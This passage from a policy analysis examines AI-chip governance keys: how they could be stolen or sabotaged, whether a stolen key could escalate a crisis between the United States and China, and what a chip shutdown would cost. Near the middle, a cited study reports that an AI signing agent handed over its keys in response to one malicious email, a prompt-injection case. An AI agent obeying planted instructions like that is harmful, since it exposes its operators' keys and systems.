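The Salt Typhoon intrusions show that systems companies build for a government's use can become targets for hackers. American law requires telephone companies to give investigators with court orders a way to listen to calls. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, another group that American officials link to China, had got into the systems that handle these wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed the next month that hackers had copied some information about court-ordered surveillance, along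 with customers' call records. The White House later counted nine affected American companies. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* also lists wiretap data among the material the group collected.

A foreign service would want wiretap records because they would show which of its agents the FBI was watching. A licensing authority's records would be attractive for similar reasons. There is no public report that Salt Typhoon used its access to shut down telephone service, so the case is better evidence of a spying risk than of a sabotage risk. Less is known about what went wrong than in Microsoft's case. The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun to investigate, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025 before they could report.

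### Signing keys with no known theft

A list of known thefts is a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, because it leaves out every key that stayed safe. The internet's root signing key has apparently stayed safe, as there is no public record of anyone stealing it. Computers use it to check that the records linking website names to numerical addresses are genuine. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those names, has used such a key since 2010 and keeps it in hardware security modules at two American sites. About four times a year, staff and trusted volunteers meet to use the key in a ceremony that anyone can watch online. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must take part.

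ICANN's key is easier to guard than a licensing key because it only signs a set of working keys for the next few months, and the working keys sign the records. A licensing authority could copy this arrangement by keeping one key in a vault and using it only to authorize working keys. If saboteurs erased the working keys, the authority could authorize new ones.

The arrangement would give less protection against copying. The security blocks in Petrie's main design have no clock and no permanent memory, so a smuggled chip would still accept a working key after the authority had retired it. A thief could use a copied key with those chips indefinitely. To prevent this, designers would need to add a permanent counter to each block, which Petrie considers for other reasons.

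Apple's signing key is a better comparison for a key in constant use. When an iPhone installs a new version of iOS, it sends Apple's servers a random number and its own identity, and the servers return a signed approval for that phone alone. This is much like the licence cycle in Petrie's 2025 design, and Apple runs it for more than a billion devices. There is no public record of anyone stealing the signing key, although police and intelligence services would find it very useful. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple sign special software to help unlock a dead attacker's phone, which suggests that the FBI could not produce the signature itself.

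These examples show that a careful organisation can protect a signing key for many years, or at least avoid any publicly known theft. Some thefts may go undetected, since Microsoft did not notice its own loss. The incentives to steal these keys also differ from those for a governance key. Nobody could stop a country's computers with ICANN's key. A state that wants to read one person's phone can often buy a tool that exploits a software flaw instead of stealing a signing key, but it might have no such substitute for a governance key.

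An intruder can also do harm by using the key without removing it from its secure hardware. In 2011 somebody broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites and kept its keys in secure hardware. The intruder made the company's systems sign at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on the email of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks of the discovery.

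### Whether chip makers' keys already give the same reach

Chip makers already hold firmware-signing keys, which a thief could use to disable chips or remove a licence check. NVIDIA supplies most of the world's AI chips, so its signing keys might affect more machines than a national licensing key would.

Intruders have stolen keys from chip and computer companies. The makers of Stuxnet disguised it with signing keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip companies, Realtek and JMicron. In 2022 a criminal group stole data from NVIDIA and published two of its code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malware look like NVIDIA's software. Those certificates had expired and covered software for Windows computers, not the firmware of AI chips. In 2023 another group published firmware-signing keys for dozens of products from the computer maker MSI.

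A service may not need the key. Petrie points out that it could persuade an employee to put a hidden weakness into firmware that the company then signs as usual. Russian intelligence achieved something similar in 2020 with SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. It hid malicious code in updates that the company signed, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The White House later said the intruders had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

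An intelligence service could often choose among several firms to target. Petrie and Aarne note that each AI accelerator contains components from different manufacturers, and that many of these components run their own firmware. A service that could not get into NVIDIA might find a supplier with weaker security.

Firmware licensing would leave this weakness in place, because the regulator's public key sits inside firmware that the manufacturer signs. Anyone with the manufacturer's key could sign a version that replaces the regulator's key with another. If a rival has a 0.9% chance of stealing enough keys to meet the regulators' three-of-five quorum, as calculated earlier, and a 10% chance of stealing the manufacturer's key, its chance of succeeding at one or both is 1 − (0.991 × 0.9), or about 10.8%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the manufacturer, and adding regulators would not reduce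 the manufacturer's share. The wired-in key in Petrie's 2025 design removes this route, but nobody can replace that key.

For sabotage, a firmware-signing key is less useful than a disablement key or the power to destroy licensing keys, because operators can refuse or delay a false update. The H100 also lets the manufacturer cancel a firmware-signing key, according to product documents that Petrie quotes. That protection is limited because chips hold some of their firmware in permanent memory, which, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, cannot be edited after manufacture.

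A rival's AI chips are already a target, and a governance key would mainly make them a more attractive one. A service that wanted to disrupt the chips would gain a faster method that gave operators fewer chances to intervene. Services would also have a new reason to steal a key, which is to unlock smuggled chips, since today's chips run without a licence.

### What AI changes

Ferren and colleagues write that AI tools can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, though the same tools can help defenders find and fix flaws on a large scale. They estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only months, so neither country can count on having much better tools than the other for long.

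Quorum signing magnifies changes in the risk to each holder. In the earlier example, a rival had a 10% chance of compromising each of five independent holders and a 0.9% chance of compromising the three it needed. If AI doubled the risk to each holder to 20%, the chance of theft would rise to 5.8%, nearly seven times as high. If AI helped the holders halve their risk to 5%, the chance of theft would fall to about 0.1%. AI could also make it easier to find a single flaw that all the holders share, which a quorum does nothing to prevent.

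Defenders gain most from AI where they can install repairs quickly. An authority can repair its servers and signing software within days, but it cannot repair a circuit in chips it has already approved. Petrie wants the security blocks to be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that they contain no logical errors. AI systems that write such proofs could make this easier, provided that engineers complete the proofs before the chips are manufactured.

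Advances in AI could also weaken the cryptography itself. For example, AI systems might help researchers find weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. RSA is an older method of signing and encryption that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. One kind of weakness might let an attacker get around protections on digital signatures, and another might make it easier to break keys in bulk.

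Weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA would not expose a sensibly designed governance key. American standards stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013, and Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures instead. The weaknesses would matter more as a warning about designs that have to last. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that chips with built-in controls would displace older ones in advanced AI work between 3.7 and 7.9 years after serious engineering started. If that work began now, the changeover would finish between 2030 and 2034. The signature method would have to withstand the AI systems of that time and of some years afterwards.

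If the signing method failed, a rival could forge licences without breaking into anything. In 2010, researchers calculated a private signing key for Sony's PlayStation 3 from signatures that Sony had published. Sony had used the same family of methods that Petrie proposes, but had made a mistake in producing the signatures. It could not fully repair consoles it had already sold, because some of the checks were fixed in their hardware. Bulk attacks would be a particular problem for an authority that relied on batch keys, since a rival that had broken one key might break the others with little extra work.

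Petrie's mixture of security blocks, some of them designed to resist quantum computers, would defend well against an unexpected breakthrough in one branch of mathematics. But the blocks that rely on shared secrets would require the authority to keep the large store of keys described above.

AI could also weaken the authority's own procedures if its staff could not review every licence request and it let AI agents do so instead. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, study agents that sign documents and software for their operators. They report that one widely used agent system gave up its keys in response to a single malicious email. Secure hardware prevents that kind of loss, but an attacker can still plant false requests in something the agent reads. They propose a series of checks that each request must pass before it reaches the hardware. For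 a licensing authority, simple fixed rules, such as a daily limit on licences for each registered chip, might be safer than an agent.

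## Would access to the key make a crisis more dangerous?

Secret access to a rival's governance key would make a crisis more dangerous if a shutdown could cripple the rival's armed forces or disable its nuclear warning systems. If the chips would be running again within hours, past cyberattacks suggest that most governments would not go to war over the shutdown. The closest evidence comes from research on nuclear command systems and ordinary hacking, and only some of it applies to chips.

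### Hidden access and misjudged strength

A state can show its nuclear missiles to a rival without making them less useful, because the rival still cannot stop them all. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that this openness helped keep the peace during the Cold War. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases. Each side could see roughly how much damage a war would do, which gave both a reason to compromise. By contrast, a state that reveals how it hacked a rival's network gives the rival a chance to shut it out. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

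The problem matters most when two nuclear powers confront each other. If one has secretly disabled the other's ability to launch, it knows it doesn't have to back down. The victim still trusts its weapons, so it also refuses to back down and takes risks it would avoid if it knew it couldn't launch.

Gartzke and Lindsay sort the outcomes by whether a rival has access, whether the victim detects an intrusion and whether it can repair the damage. Applied to a governance key, their scheme looks like this:

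| What the key's owner believes | If a rival has access | If no rival has access |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has broken in | War becomes more likely, because the owner overrates its strength | Deterrence works as normal |
| Somebody has broken in, and the owner cannot repair it | The rival can make threats, or the owner acts before it loses its chips | The rival can bluff, or the owner acts on a false alarm |
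| Somebody broke in, but the owner has repaired it | Distrust grows | Distrust grows over something that never happened |

The scheme fits well when an intruder has planted hidden software that would erase every backup of a licensing key, because the owner could remove the software after learning of it. A copied disablement key is a poor fit if the matching public key is part of the chips' wiring. The thief could prove it had the key by stopping a single chip, and the key would still work afterwards on any chip that a message could reach. The thief therefore has less need for secrecy, which makes the two sides less likely to misjudge each other.

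Misjudgement would also matter less for chips than for nuclear weapons. Governments have a fairly clear idea of what a nuclear arsenal can do, and hidden access makes that assessment wrong. Nobody can say with much confidence how much AI computing adds to military strength, so hidden access would add more error to an already rough estimate.

A shutdown may also achieve little by itself. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have carried out Canopy Wing, its Cold War plan to disrupt Soviet command, without also striking Soviet nuclear forces. An enemy whose command was disrupted would eventually recover, and would then expect an attack. Similarly, a state that shut down its rival's chips would need to use the outage for something else, such as invading a neighbour. A disabling first strike therefore makes most sense for a government that has decided, or nearly decided, to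 fight.

### How an owner could misread an intrusion

A crisis could also get worse by mistake. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways a nuclear-armed state might wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its deterrent. Each could happen to a licensing authority.

- **Spying looks like an attack.** Investigators need time to work out what a piece of malicious software does. Even if it can only copy files, the intruder could use the same flaw to bring in something worse. A service that only wanted to read licence applications might need much the same access as one that planned to erase the keys.
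- **Malicious software spreads.** An attacker rarely has a full map of the networks around its target. Software meant for one cloud company could reach the servers that deliver licences to the whole country.
- **The victim blames the wrong country.** In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States found intruders in its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States.

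The last mistake seems especially likely with a licensing key. Few groups have a use for a nuclear launch code, but smugglers and any country under export controls would like to run chips without permission. An authority that discovered a smuggling ring's intrusion during a standoff over Taiwan could easily mistake it for Chinese preparation for war.

A false alarm can occur even without an intruder. Acton points out that a state that doubts it can detect cyberattacks may blame an ordinary fault on one, and that staff may encourage this if they would otherwise be held responsible. Licensing systems would be prone to this confusion because a chip without a licence stops in the same way whatever the cause. During a crisis, a mistake like the one that caused Microsoft's key-replacement outage could look like sabotage.

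These mistakes are most dangerous when the victim thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent. A government that feared for its commercial data centres would have much less reason to use its weapons while it investigated.

### Discovery during a crisis between the United States and China

Intruders are more likely to gain access before a crisis than during one, because preparation takes months or years. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) asked what might happen if the United States or China discovered the other's pre-positioned access during a confrontation. They think discovery is more likely then, because both sides would search their networks harder. The intruder could say that it was only spying, but this assurance would be hard to trust because the intruder could change its plans without any visible sign.

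If American officials found Chinese hackers inside a licensing authority during a Taiwan crisis, Buchanan and Cunningham's analysis suggests four possible results:

1. The United States uses force, by cyberattack or conventional weapons, because it fears losing its chips.
2. It uses force mainly for other reasons, such as a wish to show resolve, and the intrusion tips the balance.
3. It decides that a shutdown would do too little harm to justify force.
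4. It takes the threat seriously but holds back, because war would cost more or because it is not sure who is responsible.

Several factors make the first result more likely. Leaders have little time, they already suspect the other side, and they may react angrily. Specialists who know that intrusions are routine may not be present when leaders decide. A licensing authority would be new, so leaders would have even less experience judging intrusions there.

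Instead of using force, a licensing authority could immediately issue extra licences from machines it trusted, so that chips would keep running for weeks even if the intruder then erased the keys. The extra licences would not help against a stolen disablement key, or if chips using Petrie's 2025 design lost power.

The evidence about how the American and Chinese governments would behave is mixed. A secret American directive of 2012 set strict controls on offensive cyber operations, which the Trump administration later relaxed as it gained confidence in American defences. A Chinese military text of 2013 acknowledged that an operator could turn surveillance into an attack with a keystroke, but considered reconnaissance unlikely to cause a crisis. In 2020 the two countries had a general defence hotline but no crisis line for cyber incidents, whereas the United States and Russia had one.

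Buchanan and Cunningham conclude that the risk of cyber intrusions escalating a crisis is real, but they cannot say how large it is. When they wrote, the United States and China had not been through a military crisis since both built cyber forces in the mid-2000s. China's apparent lack of concern might mean that it has overlooked the danger, or that both sides accept such intrusions as normal.

### When it pays to strike first

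A short calculation shows how fear of an attack can become a reason to attack. Let P be the value to a state of continued peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first, where P is greater than F and F is greater than S. The state believes that its rival will strike with probability q if it waits. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) × P + q × S, while striking is worth F. Striking is the better choice when:

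q > (P − F) ÷ (P − S)

For illustration, set P at 0, F at −20 and S at −100. The threshold is 20 ÷ 100, so the state gains by striking if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. If backups and stored licences reduce the loss from being struck from 100 to 30, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%, and the state would have to be much more certain of an attack before it struck first.

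The threshold also depends on how well a first strike protects the state that makes it:

| Value of striking first, F | S = −100 | S = −50 | S = −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 20% | 40% | 67% |
| −40 | 40% | 80% | Never |
| −60 | 60% | Never | Never |

"Never" marks cases where striking first is worse than being struck, so fear alone gives no reason to attack. All values are illustrative because nobody has measured them for chips.

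Two states that have stolen each other's chip keys have less reason to strike first than two nuclear rivals do. A nuclear first strike may destroy missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker, but shutting down a rival's chips does not destroy the rival's copy of the attacker's key, so the rival can reply in kind. Striking first would then be only a little better than striking second, unless a few extra days of computing gave a large military advantage. A state could protect itself better by storing licences or disconnecting its data centres, neither of which would threaten anyone.

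Safeguards also reassure the other side. Each state is afraid partly because its rival may strike first out of fear. If a rival can see that a country's chips would survive an attack, it has less reason to expect that country to strike first.

Access that may soon disappear has the opposite effect, because it gives a state a reason to strike before it loses that access. Gartzke and Lindsay note that engineers fixed the flaws Stuxnet used within weeks of its discovery. Suppose a state has hidden software inside its rival's licensing system. Striking first is worth −20 with that access and −60 without it. Being struck is worth −100 either way, and peace is worth 0. The state therefore gains by striking first if it puts the chance of an attack above 20% with access, or above 60% without it. If it puts the chance at 40%, it gains by striking today, but it would do better to wait if the rival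 found the software tomorrow.

A thief with a copied disablement key that the owner could not cancel would feel less of this pressure.

Licences that last for days give the owner time to recover or negotiate after saboteurs erase the keys. But an owner without a backup would also know roughly when its chips would stop working, and a government that relied on those chips for a military advantage might be tempted to use that advantage before then.

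### Evidence from wargames

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test how people behave when they can disable a rival's nuclear command system, or fear that a rival can disable theirs. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half were senior professionals.

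Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably prevent the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them.

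| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the rival's command system | 41% | 21% |
| Access, and a vulnerable system of its own | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerable system only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Players were eager to use their access. In the second scenario, 82% of teams that had access and were not vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. More than 30% of the teams without access still included a cyberattack on the command system in their written plans. Many players thought a cyberattack was less provocative than other options because it was covert. Players also often combined it with air strikes or raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of the 43 teams whose written plans included attacks on those forces, 39 also included a cyberattack on the command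 system.

Vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. Among those whose team was vulnerable and had no access of its own, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said being vulnerable made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch or handed the decision to an automatic system, and either step could lead to an accidental launch.

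Mutual vulnerability gave only limited protection. In the first scenario, teams that had access and were also vulnerable used their cyber weapon about half as often as teams with access alone. By the second scenario, that restraint had disappeared. Two states that held each other's governance keys might likewise not use them in a minor dispute but use them once war seemed close.

The results on nuclear use rest on few cases. Only 9% of the second-scenario games, or about ten teams at most, involved nuclear weapons. If the four groups were of similar size, the gap between 41% and 28% on alerts is about four teams, which could easily be chance. Players faced no live opponent, and the researchers deliberately described a stronger cyber weapon than a state is likely to have. The finding that people want to use such access is much better supported, because so many teams used it.

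In the first-strike calculation, access made the losses from striking first look small. If overconfidence leads a state to value F at −5 when its true value is −20, its threshold for striking first falls from 20% to 5%. This suggests that a state holding a stolen key is more dangerous than a state that fears for its own key. The same overconfidence would probably carry over to chips, because shutting down a data centre seems even less violent than disabling a nuclear command system.

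The vulnerable teams' restraint may not carry over to a country that fears for its AI chips. Some of those teams held back because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work, but that country would still have working missiles.

A frightened licensing authority would also have safer ways to protect itself than a frightened nuclear command. It might issue very long licences or let operators bypass the licence check. Acton warns that nuclear states might be similarly tempted to remove the electronic locks from their weapons, for fear that hackers could use the locks to prevent a launch. Bypassing a licence check cannot set off a nuclear weapon, but it would weaken control over AI just when a government at war had most reason to take risks with it.

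### How the layout of a licensing system affects the risk

Schneider's later *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) argues that the danger depends on how the network under attack is structured. If a few central hubs control everything, an attacker can be confident that one attack will have a large effect, which makes a deliberate first strike more attractive. If the same network serves nuclear and conventional forces, an attack on the conventional side can look like the start of a nuclear attack. Networks with many small, separate hubs are the hardest to knock out, but also the most expensive and least efficient to run.

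A single national licensing authority is the kind of hub that Schneider warns about. Separate keys for different batches of chips would leave an attacker less sure of how much it could stop. If military and civilian chips shared a key, an attack on a commercial AI project might also stop military systems, and the victim could mistake it for the start of a war. A separate military key would prevent that mistake, but it would also be an obviously important target.

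Schneider offers two ways to make central hubs less vulnerable. A state can build several that duplicate one another, which is safer but costs more, or it can defend a few very heavily, which is cheaper but relies on the defenders never failing. For a licensing system, the safer option would mean several independent sites, any of which could keep the country's chips running. Like dispersed backups, the additional sites would raise the risk of theft.

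Schneider worries more about false information than about the loss of a hub, because people who no longer trust their data may make terrible decisions under pressure. An intruder in a licensing system could alter records so that lawful data centres appeared to be running forbidden projects.

The argument is a theory about incentives, and there are few public cases to test it. Schneider also stresses that command hubs are the hardest targets for hackers. A licensing authority would be easier to reach because of its constant commercial traffic.

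### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

The record of real cyberattacks is much more reassuring than these theories. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, usually side with the pessimists, but they accept that states had not answered other states' cyberattacks with military force. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* likewise reports that decades of research have found that digital conflict does not usually escalate.

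A cyberattack can even replace a more violent response. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He approved a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. Lonergan concludes in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it.

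Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, argue that cyber operations have rarely led to escalation because the tools are poorly suited to it. As Healey and Jervis summarise the argument, a cyber weapon may not be ready when a crisis begins, and its effects are uncertain and often small. Using it reveals a flaw that the victim can repair. Governments also have few military responses that would suit a cyberattack.

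These weaknesses would limit an attempt to erase the licensing keys, because the intruder might miss a backup. They would matter less to a thief who had copied a disablement key, because the key would be ready to use from the day of the theft and would work on every chip that received the order.

Healey and Jervis think that the same kind of operation can calm one situation and inflame another:

| Situation | Likely effect of cyber operations |
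|---|---|
| Relative peace, or both sides want to limit the conflict | They release pressure, because they are less threatening than bombs |
| Growing tension over increasingly vital computer systems | One of them may start a crisis |
| Frequent crises with other causes | States become willing to use more aggressive ones |
| An acute crisis in which war seems likely | Both sides are tempted to attack early, which makes war more likely still |

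They support the last row by arguing that the reassuring record comes from a fairly peaceful period after the Cold War. They quote James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, who called the incentives to start a war with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous". They also cite Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, who doubts that such an attack would bring lasting gains, since the victim would fight back while repairing its systems. His doubt applies strongly to chips that recover quickly but hardly at all to chips that never restart.

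Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in survey research that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage. That reluctance should make a shutdown less likely to lead to war, but Healey and Jervis reply that it could also encourage a rival to attempt one. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) also disputes the common assumption that reversible cyberattacks offer a way out of a crisis. A stop order might therefore fail to reassure the victim even if the attacker could later cancel it.

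Judging by the peaceful record, which is a good guide to ordinary times, a government that discovered a stolen key would probably expel the intruder, complain and perhaps impose sanctions. But the record contains very few crises in which two major powers already expected to fight each other, so it is much less useful for predicting what a government would do in one.

### Chips in military and nuclear warning systems

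The danger would be much greater if a nuclear power's warning systems depended on governed chips. Schneider describes how modern states send data from satellites and other sensors to large processing centres, where machine-learning software helps analysts look for signs of an attack. Many of these centres serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The public does not know how many use chips that a governance key might cover.

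A shutdown that reached such a centre could look like an attempt to blind a country just before a nuclear strike, even if the attacker only wanted to slow a commercial AI project. Acton notes that American policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. The United States might therefore respond with nuclear threats even if it was confident that its own weapons would survive.

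The obvious precaution is to exempt these systems, so that their chips need no licence and do not respond to stop orders. The exemption could be small, because warning centres would probably need far fewer chips than the largest AI projects. But it would have to cover everything the centres rely on, including any contractor that processes their data on governed chips.

An exemption would also let a government claim that chips were for missile warning while using them to train a dangerous AI system, and the government would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors into the building to check. One solution might be a factory-set version of RAND's "fixed set", which would let the exempt chips analyse sensor data in small groups but make them hard to combine for a large training run.

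### Proposals for restraint

States could also agree to leave each other's keys alone. Acton proposes two kinds of restraint for nuclear systems that could extend to chips. First, each state could require its leader's approval for any cyber operation against a rival's nuclear command. Before deciding, the leader would hear from experts on how the rival might react and see at least one option that left nuclear systems alone. Second, rivals could promise each other not to conduct such operations. Nobody could fully verify the promise, but a state that broke it would risk discovery and a response in kind.

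The idea has some support, and there is some evidence that it might work. Buchanan and Cunningham report that Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals for both countries to stay out of nuclear command systems. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. American officials judged in 2018 that Chinese activity was below its earlier level, and Acton infers that China had largely stopped hacking for commercial gain. But the agreement did not cover pre-positioning like Volt Typhoon's.

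Gartzke and Lindsay are more doubtful, because a ban on a technique that depends on deception is hard to monitor. The wargames give another reason for doubt, since so many players used their access as soon as the crisis became severe.

A promise to leave governance keys alone would in one respect be easier to define than a similar promise about nuclear command. Nuclear command shares many networks with conventional forces, whereas governments could publish a list of the organisations that hold governance keys. But a country under export controls would want something in return for giving up a valuable way to run smuggled chips. It would give up less if it promised only not to erase keys or send false stop orders. However, an intruder who has broken in to copy a key may also be able to destroy it, so the victim would still have to trust the intruder's intentions.

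A crisis line between licensing authorities would be a more modest step. If chips stopped working without explanation, specialists on each side could quickly ask their counterparts what they knew. The counterparts might lie, but even a short delay in responding to the failure would give engineers time to look for an ordinary fault.

A country can partly protect its licensing system without relying on a rival's promise. Schneider and colleagues recommend building nuclear networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between them, so that an attacker loses confidence in its cyber weapons. A licensing system could have the same effect if it had several signing sites, stored licences and a rehearsed plan for restarting chips. A rival that expected the chips to survive would have less to gain by attacking first.

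## How much damage a shutdown of chips would do

A state has reason to strike first only if the strike would badly hurt its rival, so the appeal of a stolen governance key depends on how much computing a shutdown would cost. Four things largely determine that:

- the share of a country's AI computing that runs on governed chips
- how long each licence lasts
- how long engineers take to restore the supply of licences
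- how far the armed forces and essential services rely on the chips that stop

Governed chips provide none of the world's AI computing at first, but their share could rise quickly. *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued and a key controlled every new chip from a certain date, governed chips would provide about 60% of the world's AI computing after one year and 84% after two.

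### What an interruption costs

Suppose that each licence lasts L days, that licences expire evenly over time, and that an attacker stops all renewals until engineers restore them R days later. A chip with at least R days left on its licence loses nothing. The average loss across the whole fleet depends on which of the two periods is longer:

1. If R is at most L, a share R/L of the chips stop before renewals resume, and those chips stand idle for R/2 days on average. The fleet loses R/L × R/2 = R²/(2L) days of work.
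2. If R is greater than L, every chip stops, after L/2 days on average. The fleet loses R − L/2 days of work.

If restoration takes 10 days, 30-day licences cost about 1.7 days of the whole fleet's work, and one-day licences cost 9.5. The same formulas give these losses, in days of work:

| Licence length | Restored in 3 days | Restored in 10 days | Restored in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
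| 7 days | 0.6 | 6.5 | 26.5 |
| 30 days | 0.15 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 90 days | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5 |

These figures are for a fully governed fleet. If governed chips did only 60% of a country's AI computing, the loss of 1.7 days would fall to 1 day. The loss would also be smaller if chips slowed down instead of stopping when their licences ran out.

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, but the paper's calculation assumes two licences a day. With half-day licences, a ten-day interruption would stop work for 9.75 days, so chips would have almost none of the buffer Petrie recommends.

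The damage would depend on when licences expire as well as how long they last. If an authority renewed every licence on the first of the month, an attacker who struck the day before could stop the whole fleet almost at once. If operators topped up each 30-day allowance when half of it remained, every chip would always have at least 15 days left, and a ten-day interruption would stop none of them. But the authority would also have to wait at least 15 days for a dangerous project's licences to run out.

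The average could understate the damage to a large training run, which needs thousands of chips at the same time. If 10,000 chips had 30-day licences with unrelated expiry dates, the first would stop about four minutes after renewals ended. Operators could keep spare chips or give every chip in a cluster the same expiry date. With a shared date, some clusters would stop early and others would run for weeks.

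### Restarts, stop orders and permanent damage

In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip's allowance returns to zero at power-on, so a long licence does not protect a chip that restarts. If an attacker stopped renewals and immediately cut the power to half the fleet, that half would lose all ten days, and the fleet's average loss with 30-day licences would rise from 1.7 days to 5.8.

Ordinary restarts would also add to the damage. If each chip restarted at random about once every 30 days, the loss would be about 2.4 days. Operators could postpone planned maintenance once they knew about the interruption, but not crashes. Petrie's earlier firmware design handles restarts better, because a restarted chip can load a stored licence.

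A direct "off" order does more damage than an interruption because chips stop working immediately. Every chip that receives the order loses all R days, however long its licence is. The order might never reach a stolen chip, but a foreign intelligence service would mostly want to stop lawful data centres, which are much easier to reach.

In the worst case, a saboteur would do permanent damage by erasing every copy of a licensing key whose public key is part of the chips' wiring. Recovery would then take as long as replacing the chips. At the current rate of growth, the world's chip makers would need about nine months to produce as much computing power as already exists. The new chips would need a different public key, which could add to the delay.

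Replacement could take much longer in a war over Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips inside AI data centres.

### Which work would stop

A shutdown of AI chips would affect fewer systems than a general computer failure. Banks' account records, telephone networks and most government databases run mainly on ordinary processors, which the published proposals would not cover. Stored data would also survive.

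Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A state that stopped every governed chip to delay one rival project would therefore mostly harm other companies and their customers.

The military effect depends on what the chips were doing. A ten-day stop would delay a training run by about ten days, plus the time to repeat any work since the last saved copy. That delay is unlikely to decide a war. But losing AI systems that sort satellite images or select targets could matter within hours, unless the armed forces could return to slower methods. There are no public figures on how many governed chips such systems might use.

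Long licences would help essential users more than the fleet-wide average suggests, provided that operators could move work between machines. Suppose essential services needed a fifth of a country's AI chips. With 30-day licences, enough chips would keep running for 24 days, compared with about 19 hours for one-day licences. The government would need to decide in advance whose work had priority, and the machines would need to stay powered.

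### Who has more to lose

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and smaller Chinese manufacturers.

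Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that compares a chip's maximum speed on paper with that of NVIDIA's H100. The uncertainty is large, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of China's AI computing | H100-equivalents | Likely range | Could a key for American-designed chips cover it? |
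|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | No |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Yes |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Mostly |

The figures give an idea of what each country would risk if a governance key could shut down future chips. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the United States' 72% share is about 14 million. A single key that covered all American-designed chips would put those 14 million at risk, along with just under 2 million available to China. The United States would begin with about five times as much computing power as China, but after a complete shutdown it would have only its exempt or older chips, while China would still have about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

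If each chip designer instead has its own key, a rival that stole only NVIDIA's could do enormous damage and still leave the United States with more AI computing power than China. NVIDIA accounts for a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI. Google designs many of its own chips, and Epoch AI puts their combined power at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI computing power available to China.

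As China buys more AI chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, it has less to fear from the United States answering a shutdown in kind. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the market researcher IDC for data-centre AI chips in the first half of the year.

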